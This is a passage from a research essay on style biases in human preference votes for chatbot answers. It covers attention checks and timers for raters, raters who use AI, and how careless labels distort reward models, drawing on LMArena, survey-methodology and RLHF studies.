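LMSYS normalized the differences to make the coefficients comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. An answer with one standard deviation more bold passages than such a rival wins only 50.5% of the time.

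Small effects can change a ranking when many models are close together. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are very old now, but Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking stopped using it by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

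### Tone and waiting time

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the formula. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis made almost no difference.

Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which a preference for cheerfulness doesn't easily explain. In LMArena's examples, the very negative answer bluntly and correctly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while the negative one scolds the user over the wording of a riddle and then answers it incorrectly. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that answers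 with different tone labels may also differ in accuracy.

Tone also matters to people who judge a whole conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, users rated their own conversations of 20 to 23 messages. How much they liked a conversation correlated with how closely they felt the system matched their style, at 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for informative ones. This could be a halo effect, since liking was about as closely related to ratings of empathy and engagement. Third-party raters' judgments of the style match were only weakly related to how much users liked the conversation. A third-party rater who falls back on tone may therefore perceive it differently from the user.

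Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes that people cast in the middle of their own chats. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other response and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with ties allowed. These win rates don't separate the effect of length from any tendency of better models to write more. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often writes long answers, from first place to fourth.

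People in Scale AI's data also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. The company suggests they may take the wait as a sign of deeper thinking. But a model that works longer on a hard question may also write a better answer, so raters may have been responding to quality rather than to the wait itself.

### Bias or quality?

A positive length coefficient doesn't show that raters are making a mistake. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and better. The formula has only one strength for each model, averaged over all questions. If a model's answer to one question is unusually good and unusually long, the improvement isn't reflected in that average, so it is attributed to length.

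Similarly, in the table above, the coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula includes length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore related to length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. The length coefficient might shrink in the same way if the formula included a good measure of quality.

Style features also tend to change together. In one comparison in *PRISM-X (2026)*, a study of models fine-tuned for individual users, the personalized models' replies were about a third longer than the baseline's and scored higher for sycophancy and for seeking a relationship with the user. If people preferred such replies for their flattery, a formula that included only length would give length too much weight.

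Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by planting the flaws. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji) gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate faults. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had language models write answers in a more or less assertive style. Crowd workers tended to miss more factual errors when the wording was assertive. A shared preference for good explanations can't easily explain this, because the workers were looking for errors rather than choosing the answer they liked.

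### What else human votes reward

People respond to accuracy, though perhaps less than they should. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used 29 properties of answers to predict votes from Chatbot Arena, and estimated how often an answer would win if it were better in one property and equal in all others. An answer with fewer severe errors would win 63% of the time, and one with fewer moderate errors 52%. Fewer minor errors made no real difference (49%). In chitchat and questions about values, people favored length most. They also clearly disliked answers that stated a model's limits.

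GPT-4-Turbo seemed more sensitive to severe errors, with an estimated win rate of 76% for the answer with fewer of them. But Li and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo to find the errors, which gave it an advantage. It would naturally penalize the errors it could recognize, while people may have noticed others. The researchers left out multi-turn conversations, so the results don't measure how these preferences change as a conversation goes on.

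Preferences also vary between groups of raters. *What's In My Human Feedback? (2025)* found that annotators for two well-known datasets disliked jokes, while Reddit users liked them. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. The earlier *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that five to ten simple features accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. One example it gives is a response with several paragraphs and headers. But if good answers usually have these features, the features can predict many votes without being the reason for them.

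Substance seems to have a large effect too. In an economic model of LMArena votes, Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's estimated welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. For coding, the share is 71%.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied expert raters. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers to medical questions and also scored the answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers tested how well different groups of features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a pseudo-R² that is zero when the features don't help at all:

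| Features | Pseudo-R² |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing or advising the user to seek help | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features (length, clarity and completeness) explain slightly more of the preferences than safety does. But clinicians rated clarity and completeness, and it is hard to judge whether a medical answer is complete without reading it. The surface features and safety ratings also overlap a great deal. If they had captured separate reasons for a choice, the combined figure should have been well above 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raised the figure by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to those three features raised it by 0.14.

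The clinicians rarely contradicted their own ratings. They chose the answer they had rated less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had rated more harmful in 4.0%. In another 37% to 42% of comparisons, they gave both answers the same score for accuracy or for harm, so they must have chosen on some other basis. Using length or clarity to break a tie is less worrying than letting either outweigh a medical error. The ratings may still understate the problem if polish also led the clinicians to rate an answer as more accurate.

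### Why more reading could mean more reliance on cues

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) studied when people judge a message by its content and when they use a shortcut. Students read a message with two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Some expected to discuss the topic later, which gave them a reason to think about it. Six arguments changed these students' opinions more than two did, and the person's likability made little difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments.

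Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, also varied the quality of the arguments. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for requiring a comprehensive exam before graduation. When students thought the exam could affect them, adding strong arguments increased their support, while adding weak ones reduced it. When they thought the change was years away, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak.

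The number of arguments influenced the more involved students in one experiment and the less involved students in the other. This makes sense if readers can use quantity either as real evidence or as a shortcut for judging quality. A careful reader has good reason to prefer six sound arguments to two, while a careless reader may prefer nine bad arguments to three. A preference for longer responses is therefore poor evidence of careless reading unless we know whether the extra text is any good. Padding is a better test of careless reading because it should attract careless readers and put careful ones off.

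Essay grading raises the same problem. In 2005, Les Perelman, who directed a writing program at MIT, looked at graded sample essays for the SAT, an American college entrance test, and found that the longer ones almost always had higher scores. But better writers may have more to say in the time allowed. Showing that graders reward length itself would require an experiment that lengthens essays without improving them.

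A long transcript could make a rater on a fixed fee behave like the less involved students, because reading it properly takes more effort for the same pay. But both persuasion experiments varied how much the topic mattered to the readers, not how much they had to read. Applying their results to transcripts assumes that length and low involvement have similar effects.

### A model that would test the claim

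The second claim needs a formula in which the effect of style can change with the length of the transcript:

log-odds that the rater prefers A = b₁Q + b₂S + b₃(S × L)

Q is how much better A is than B, and S is how much more A has of a style cue that raters like, such as length or a friendly tone. L is the number of doublings in transcript length from 1,000 words, so it is 0 for a transcript of 1,000 words and 3 for one of 8,000. The coefficient b₂ is the effect of S at 1,000 words, and b₃ is how much that effect changes with each doubling. If the claim is right, b₃ should be positive.

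Suppose b₂ is 0.25, b₃ is 0.10, and A leads by one unit of style. That lead adds 0.25 to the log-odds that raters choose A at 1,000 words and 0.55 at 8,000. If B's higher quality subtracts 0.40 from those log-odds, raters wrongly choose A 46% of the time with the short transcript and 54% with the long one.

The sign of b₃ can be misleading if raters also become less consistent as transcripts grow, because random choices pull every coefficient toward zero. For example, the effect of quality might fall from 1.00 to 0.40 while the effect of style falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The estimate of b₃ would then be negative, even though style's influence relative to quality had doubled. The formula should therefore also include quality multiplied by length, so researchers can compare how quickly the two effects change.

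There seems to be no published estimate of b₃ for transcript length. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* breaks down style effects by prompt category, but a multi-turn category would group two-turn conversations with 50-turn ones, and the subjects may differ as well.

Researchers could make a first attempt at this question with public data. LMArena released 140,000 votes from 2025 with the full conversations, token counts and formatting counts, and its open-source *Arena-Rank* code can already include extra features such as style. Users can keep chatting after a vote, and about 70% of votes are the first in their conversation. If that share holds for the whole dataset, researchers could compare about 98,000 first votes with 42,000 later ones. That should be enough to detect a change of about 0.03 in a length coefficient of 0.25, though this estimate ignores ties and repeat voters.

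Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because the dataset has no independent measure of each answer's quality. If longer answers are more useful late in a conversation, perhaps because users have moved on to harder requests, b₃ would be positive even if voters read carefully. Third-party raters have to read the whole conversation from scratch, so they may have more reason to take shortcuts than Arena voters, who wrote the questions and saw the conversation develop.

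### The closest evidence so far

The most suggestive result comes from Elhassan and colleagues, who ranked models by clinicians' preferences and by accuracy, separately for short and long responses. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.62 for short responses and 0.01 for long ones. The correlation between preference and harmlessness fell from 0.25 to −0.14.

These correlations are very imprecise because they come from only about a dozen models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.9, and one of 0.01 with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.6. The tasks also differed. Clinicians judged half of the long responses inaccurate, compared with a quarter of the short ones, and some models more often had to interpret images such as heart traces, where failures were very common. A weaker link between preference and accuracy also doesn't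 necessarily mean that style mattered more, since the clinicians may just have been less consistent.

Elhassan and colleagues also split the data by the length of the medical question, which is more like a shared history. They report a mismatch between preference and safety for both short and long questions. But half the questions had 46 words or fewer, so even most of the long ones were short compared with a conversation.

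Arena found a new bias toward the response on the left in longer conversations, and now corrects for it. The bias appeared in comparisons that Arena began collecting in March 2026, when it started turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two models. These comparisons include earlier messages and tend to involve longer and harder requests. Unlike length or tone, position can't reflect quality when the order is random, so the bias is good evidence that some people chose with little thought.

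It is weaker evidence that the earlier messages caused the left-side bias. The comparison interrupts people who are trying to get something done, and they may click on the first response just to continue. Arena also discards votes to skip these comparisons, so every counted vote favors one side, while its standard comparisons allow ties. That difference alone could make the bias more visible.

### Why long conversations could make cues matter less

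A long conversation also gives people more than style to judge, since some faults show only over several turns. People who have explained in detail what they want may be harder to impress with a long, generic answer.

*MemUse (2026)*, a study of memory in long-term conversations with AI, offers some support for this. Its 16 users gave less credit to longer replies in sessions where they returned more often to earlier topics. Long replies still helped if they were specific, but did harm if they were generic and ignored the user's history. The drop in credit for length is the nearest thing to an estimate of b₃, though it is tied to returns to earlier topics rather than transcript length. Its sign is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The evidence that specificity matters is uneven, with a p-value of 0.084 in one analysis and 0.001 in another. Like Arena voters, the users rated their own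 conversations.

The later votes in LMArena's data give mixed evidence. After each vote, the site passes the winning answer to two new models as context. Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tend to write long answers, so Gemini's decline could mean that length impressed people less as the conversation went on. But o3 and o4-mini also did worse, and Scale AI found that these two often use little formatting. Gemini's decline was smaller when the previous winner was another Gemini model, so part of the explanation may be how well a model continues from another model's answer.

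Style cues could have a stronger effect in longer transcripts even as raters choose the worse response less often. In the earlier example, the worse response's style advantage grew from 0.25 to 0.55 as the transcript went from 1,000 to 8,000 words, while the quality gap stayed at 0.40. If the extra turns exposed enough mistakes to widen that gap to 1.20, raters would choose the worse response 34% of the time, compared with 46% for the short transcript. But the wider gap would only help if raters read far enough to find those mistakes.

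## Can attention checks and timers catch raters who skim?

To find out how far raters read, developers can add attention checks or record what raters do on the page. Most of these tools come from survey research, where the main worry is people who click through without reading anything. Raters who skim a long transcript are harder to catch because they do read some of it.

| Tool | What the rater has to do | What passing shows |
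| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed answer | Choose the answer that the item asks for, such as "4" | Read one line |
| Absurd or obvious statement | Give the only sensible answer | Read one line |
| Hidden instruction | Follow an unusual request inside a longer text | Reached and understood one sentence |
| Comprehension question | Answer a factual question about the text | Read or found the relevant passage |
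| Known-answer item | Pick the response that is clearly better | Noticed a difference, or guessed |
| Minimum time | Stay on the page long enough | Had time to read |
| Scrolling or word coverage | Move through the text | Had the text in view, or pointed at it |

Attention checks and timers don't show that someone read all of a long transcript. Checks that tell raters which answer to choose, or that ask them about an absurd statement, show little more than basic alertness.

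Putting a check inside the conversation doesn't necessarily catch raters who skim. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls, annotators had to find a quoted line of dialogue and tick the box next to it. People can do that by scanning for the words without following the conversation. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, asked which of two responses placed the advertisement earlier. Raters have to look at both responses to answer, but they can stop reading each one at the advertisement.

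### What long checks measure

A longer check also tests whether people understand its instructions, so it may not be better suited to long texts. In *Do Instructional Manipulation Checks Measure Inattention or Miscomprehension?*, Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 university staff and students during a survey about travel. An 11-word check asked them to leave one item blank, and a 105-word paragraph ended with a similar instruction. Everyone passed the short check, but six failed the long one.

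Four of those six had read the long check thoroughly. On average, the people who failed looked at it for about as long as those who passed (23 seconds against 22), but they rested their eyes longer on each point (277 milliseconds against 226), which usually means the text took more effort. One man spent a minute on it and read it twice. He was thinking about his last holiday, the apparent subject of the question, and went back to make sure he had ticked all his activities.

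Passing didn't prove careful reading either. Two of the 15 people who passed had skipped part of the text, and one looked at it for less than eight seconds, a pace of about 800 words a minute.

Babakhani and colleagues recommend considering how long a rater spent on a check as well as whether they passed. Someone who fails quickly probably didn't read the check, while someone who fails slowly probably misunderstood it. A rater who misunderstands instructions may also judge transcripts badly, but better training could help in a way that a warning to pay attention would not. The sample is too small to estimate how common each problem is. Everyone in it had a degree and knew a camera was recording their eyes, so both problems may be more common among ordinary raters.

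A much larger experiment also supports using short checks. Mancosu, Ladini and Vezzoni (2019), in *‘Short is Better’*, gave 3,000 participants in an Italian election survey one of three versions of a hidden instruction. The longest had about 105 words in English translation and the shortest about 60. The pass rate was 22% for the longest version, 35% for the middle one and 50% for the shortest.

People who passed the attention check tended to give better answers. On six questions about democracy, some worded positively and some negatively, 13% of those who failed gave the same answer to every question, compared with 1% of those who passed. But people who passed the shortest version of the check answered these questions about as well as those who passed the longest, so the longest version seems to have rejected many people whose answers were just as good.

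The versions differed in more than length, because the two longer ones also had a decoy question about which news website people visit, which the instruction told them to ignore. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues show in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* how much it matters when an instruction contradicts the question. They randomly assigned different checks to about 2,900 members of the German panel that Rettig and Blom used and 3,800 members of a Swedish one.

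| Share who passed | Germany | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed answer, with a contradictory question | 67% | 69% |
| Instructed answer, without the contradiction | – | 94% |
| Hidden instruction about news sites, with a contradictory question | – | 49% |
| Hidden instruction about news sites, without the contradiction | – | 68% |
| Obvious statement ("I am currently taking part in a survey") | 82% | 99% |
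| Counting the zeros in a table | 99.6% | 99% |
| Adding 2 and 3 | 98% | 100% |

The contradiction lowered the pass rate by 22 percentage points on average. This could explain much of the gap between the middle and shortest versions in Italy, but not the drop that Rettig and Blom found, because all their versions contained the same contradiction.

Almost everyone counted the zeros correctly, which takes more effort than choosing "strongly disagree". Because the checks were randomly assigned, most people who failed the instructed-answer check would probably have passed the counting task. When the researchers asked the German participants who failed the instructed-answer check what had happened, 31% said they hadn't noticed an instruction, 18% said they had deliberately ignored it, and 51% said they had followed it.

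People who passed a check at the start of the Swedish survey passed another one later 86% of the time, compared with 74% for those who had failed, so a single check is a weak measure of a person's attention in general. Lundmark and colleagues conclude that none of their checks identified people who gave poor data. This conflicts with the Italian result, perhaps because the Swedish study measured data quality by skipped questions and the effects of an experiment rather than by identical answers. Skipped questions were rare in every group, at about 1%, which left little room for a difference.

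### Questions about the text

Comprehension questions are closer to what a rater has to do. In *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) had people read a short news-style passage, usually about 140 words, and then answer factual questions about it on a new page, without being able to go back. Everyone then took part in an experiment that used a different text. The experimental text had stronger effects on people who had answered the questions correctly, which suggests they also read it more closely. The questions predicted these stronger effects slightly better than other measures of attention did.

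Writing attention-check questions for a long transcript is difficult. Skimmers did well on main ideas in Duggan and Payne's experiments, so a question about the gist won't catch them. Asking about a small detail will flag careful readers who have forgotten it. Letting raters look back solves the memory problem but also lets skimmers search for the answer. The best questions may be about something that changed during the conversation, such as which of three plans the user finally chose, because someone who has read only the opening will probably give an outdated answer.

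Known-answer items test the judgment itself. They are comparisons for which the developer already knows the better response. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a rater who pays attention to a share θ of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. If attentive raters choose the expected response with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability

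θp + (1 − θ)/2

When attentive raters always agree, a rater who pays attention half the time is right on 75% of the items instead of 100%. When attentive raters split 60 to 40, the half-attentive rater is right on 55% and a fully attentive one on 60%, so it would take hundreds of items to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend items that have very certain answers and look like normal items. In their experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, such items were better than instructed checks at revealing how raters behaved.

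An attention check for long transcripts is more useful if only raters who read everything can be sure which one is better. For example, the two transcripts could be equally good except for one serious error, placed at random. Making one transcript bad from start to finish is the easiest way to make the answer certain, but skimmers will notice that too.

Items with a known error take up a lot of rater time. A rater who reads 60% of each pair and guesses after missing the error will be right 80% of the time, and will get all of five items right 33% of the time and all of ten 11% of the time. If each pair consists of two 3,000-word transcripts, ten items take more than four hours to read and produce no new data. Comprehension questions add much less reading time, because they can go with transcripts that the rater has to judge anyway.

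A pass mark also means little unless we know the number of checks. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, kept only raters who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. If there are eight checks with two options each, a rater who guesses at random has a 14% chance of passing.

Attention can also change during a session. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of word-ranking and word-selection tasks, placed known-answer items at positions 1, 2, 11, 12 and 21 to test people at the beginning, middle and end. The equivalent for a rater who spends 25 minutes reading one transcript would be to ask questions about the transcript's beginning, middle and end.

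### Timers, activity records and written explanations

Minimum times work better for audio than for text. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) mentions rejecting answers submitted before the recording could have finished. Text has no fixed playing time, so a limit such as Rettig and Blom's rejects some fast readers who read everything and accepts some slow raters who skimmed.

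A minimum reading time short enough for fast readers also lets many skimmers pass. At 400 words a minute, two separate 3,000-word transcripts take 15 minutes to read. If a developer sets the minimum at 15 minutes, someone reading at the average speed of 238 words a minute can stop after about 60% of the text and still pass.

A scrolling record can show that a rater never opened the last third of a transcript, but it can't show that the rater read what was on the screen. Word coverage is more detailed, but in PreferRead it was almost the same for workers who agreed and those who disagreed. These records are probably most useful for finding extreme cases.

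Another approach is to make raters do some work on each part of the conversation. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) lists skipped context as a common problem in crowd work. Its interface required workers to rate every turn of a dialogue before rating the whole, and the study excluded those who agreed with experts on less than 30% of hidden tests. This makes skipping harder, though workers can still click through the turns. Rating every turn also takes time. A batch of 20 dialogues took about 40 minutes, and a transcript with 100 turns would need 100 ratings before the one the developer wants.

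People can write a sensible explanation for a choice they didn't make, so written explanations may be weaker evidence of reading than they seem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 Prolific workers compare short chatbot responses and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Workers pointed out the swap only 9% of the time. One worker chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

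This doesn't show that the workers read carelessly. They may have forgotten which of two similar responses they had picked, or trusted the page over their own memory. Some awareness of the swaps showed in 40% of them. Still, a rater's plausible explanation for a choice is weak evidence that the rater carefully compared both responses before choosing.

### Effects on later answers and on who remains

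Some survey researchers worry that checks change how people answer the questions that follow. Kung, Kwok and Brown tested this in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* (2018), using 816 people and a standard questionnaire about behavior at work. People who had seen a check gave much the same answers as people who hadn't. The position of the check made no difference in the Italian survey either. But Kung and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Hauser and Schwarz in which people who had just seen a check spent longer on a reasoning task and relied less on intuition.

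That side effect would be welcome with raters, because a developer wants them to read more carefully than they otherwise might, while a survey is supposed to record what people would say anyway. If the effect exists, though, it may not last through a long transcript.

Excluding people who fail checks has clearer disadvantages. In the Italian survey, university graduates were about 8 percentage points more likely to pass than the least educated group, and people very interested in politics were about 20 points more likely than those with no interest. Rettig and Blom's time limit, in contrast, wrongly flagged many highly educated people. A project that uses both methods could lose slow readers who misunderstand the check and fast readers who understand the text.

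Excluding raters can also change the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The new labels may be better, but the change alone doesn't prove it. Developers should at least compare the labels before and after exclusion.

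In an experiment on transcript length, excluding raters who fail an attention check can hide the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose 80% of raters pass a check inside a short transcript and 40% pass the same check inside a long one. If researchers drop everyone who fails, they compare the most attentive 40% of the long-transcript group with 80% of the short-transcript group. Long transcripts could then look harmless even if they made most raters skim. Kane and colleagues avoid this problem by giving everyone the same check before randomly assigning them to a transcript length.

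### Raters who use AI

All these tools depend on raters reading the transcript themselves. A rater can instead give it to a chatbot and ask for a summary, an explanation or a verdict.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes how contractors rate ChatGPT's responses to real users. According to leaked documents and an anonymous source, the material can include whole conversations. Contractors read the user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. The summary works somewhat like a comprehension question, because it is hard to write without reading the prompt. But it doesn't test whether contractors read the responses, and they can have a chatbot write it.

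A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on more leaked documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. Two of them said that companies had dismissed people for using AI. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and very fast work. Under an internal document, they may not use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The article gives no figures on how common the practice is.

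Xu and Malkin (2026) found in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that very fast work was not a reliable sign of AI use in their survey. They recorded copying, pasting, typing and switching browser tabs, and suspected people of using AI if they repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using it. Suspected users took a median of 607 seconds and everyone else took 372, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Speed may be a better clue with long transcripts, because a chatbot saves little time on a five-minute survey but could save most of the 25 minutes needed to read two 3,000-word transcripts.

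Only 67% of suspected AI users answered the survey's comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other respondents, although all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested got it right. The researchers think that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions.

The researchers suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, compared with 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Making the survey ten minutes long instead of five didn't increase suspected AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce it, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

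AI systems can also complete a whole survey without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Because such systems exist, passing every check no longer shows that a human took the survey.

Such systems may not yet fill out most surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged as probably not human fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. When the researchers gave chatbots the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. The low figure also doesn't cover people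 who get help from a chatbot in another window. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen answers written by AI.

Combining several kinds of check works better than relying on one. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents on a survey. Each agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' written answers differed from human ones much more than their timing or ratings did, so raters' written explanations may be worth keeping as a check. But the comparison relied on answers from more than 3,000 people to the same questions, and a rating project rarely has more than a few explanations for each transcript.

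Raters who read an AI summary and then choose for themselves are even harder to detect. They may know more about the transcript than raters who skimmed it, but those who use summaries from the same model will miss the same details.

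## What do poorly read transcripts do to a reward model, and can more raters make up for it?

Careless reading harms a reward model most when raters all make the same mistake. If raters guess at random because they haven't read a transcript, their mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. But if they all pick the longer or friendlier conversation, the mistakes add up, and the reward model learns to give high scores for length or friendliness.

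### How vote shares become scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer one response to another determines the gap between their scores. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, training pushes A's score toward a lead of 1.39 points. If 60% prefer A, the lead is only 0.41, and if fewer than half do, B gets the higher score.

Developers usually treat each label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes as an idealized assumption. If some raters didn't read the transcript, the share of votes each response gets reflects both what people want and what they noticed at a glance.

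### When careless raters guess

Suppose careful readers pick the better of two long conversations 80% of the time, but 40% of raters guess. The share who pick the better one is then

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68

The better conversation still wins, but its margin over chance falls from 30 percentage points to 18, and its lead in score falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller margin equally well takes about (30/18)² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. The true multiple is somewhat higher for a pair this clear, because votes that split 68 to 32 also vary more than votes that split 80 to 20. A majority of five careful raters is right 94% of the time, and the mixed group needs 17 raters to match that.

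Experiments with deliberately reversed labels also suggest that reward models can tolerate a lot of guessing. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. With 30% of labels reversed, most of the models kept more than 90% of their accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. In the example above, only 20% of labels are reversed, because raters guess on 40% and half their guesses are right.

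Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it doesn't show how much the gap between the scores has shrunk. Shen and colleagues found that as they reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. Wu measured the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point.

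Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the models had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

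Random labels seem to hurt reward models most on difficult comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomizing 25% of labels lowered the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.84 to 0.80, and the reasoning score from 0.80 to 0.72. Raters' actual mistakes are probably also more common on difficult comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and long transcripts presumably contain more of these prompts.

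Wu tested clustered mistakes by reversing only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The small-gap test is a worst case for guessing, because Wu reversed every close pair, while raters who guessed would get half of them right.

### When careless raters follow the same cue

Now suppose the better conversation is the plainer one, and 70% of raters skim and judge by style. Careful readers still pick the better conversation 80% of the time, but skimmers pick it only 30% of the time:

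0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.45

The worse conversation now wins, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong:

| Raters per pair | Majority is right if 40% guess | Majority is right if 70% follow style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 45% |
| 5 | 81% | 41% |
| 25 | 97% | 31% |
| 101 | over 99% | 16% |

With these numbers, the majority goes wrong once more than 60% of raters skim.

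A developer might not notice the problem from overall accuracy. When the better conversation is also the showier one, skimmers pick it 70% of the time, and the share among all raters rises to 73%. If the better conversation is showier in half the pairs and plainer in the other half, raters pick it 59% of the time overall, which looks like ordinary noise. But a reward model that exactly fits the vote shares for both kinds of pair has to add or subtract 0.60 points for style and only 0.40 for quality. Labeling more pairs makes these estimates more precise without changing them.

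### What averaging can and can't do

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of several ratings:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one rating and k is the number of raters. Averaging leaves the real differences between items unchanged but divides the variance of the raters' independent errors by k. For example, if one rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of five has a reliability of 0.68.

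*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to chatbot responses. Ninety-four people read a conversation and then rated two possible next responses on a slider from 1 to 100. Half read the responses and half heard them in computer-generated speech. The table takes its figures for one rater from the paper and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate the rest.

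| Raters averaged | Reliability, text | Reliability, audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.50 moderate and 0.75 good. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that reliability is poor with one rater and moderate with three or four, and that with about nine it is good for audio and nearly good for text. These figures are for ratings of single responses, so some of the reliability may come from prompts that drew two good responses or two bad ones. That kind of agreement doesn't help anyone choose between two responses to the same prompt.

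The formula also counts any tendency the raters share as signal, even if it is a bias. If a hundred raters skim the transcripts and all prefer the longer conversation, their average rating will be highly reliable, but it will measure length rather than quality.

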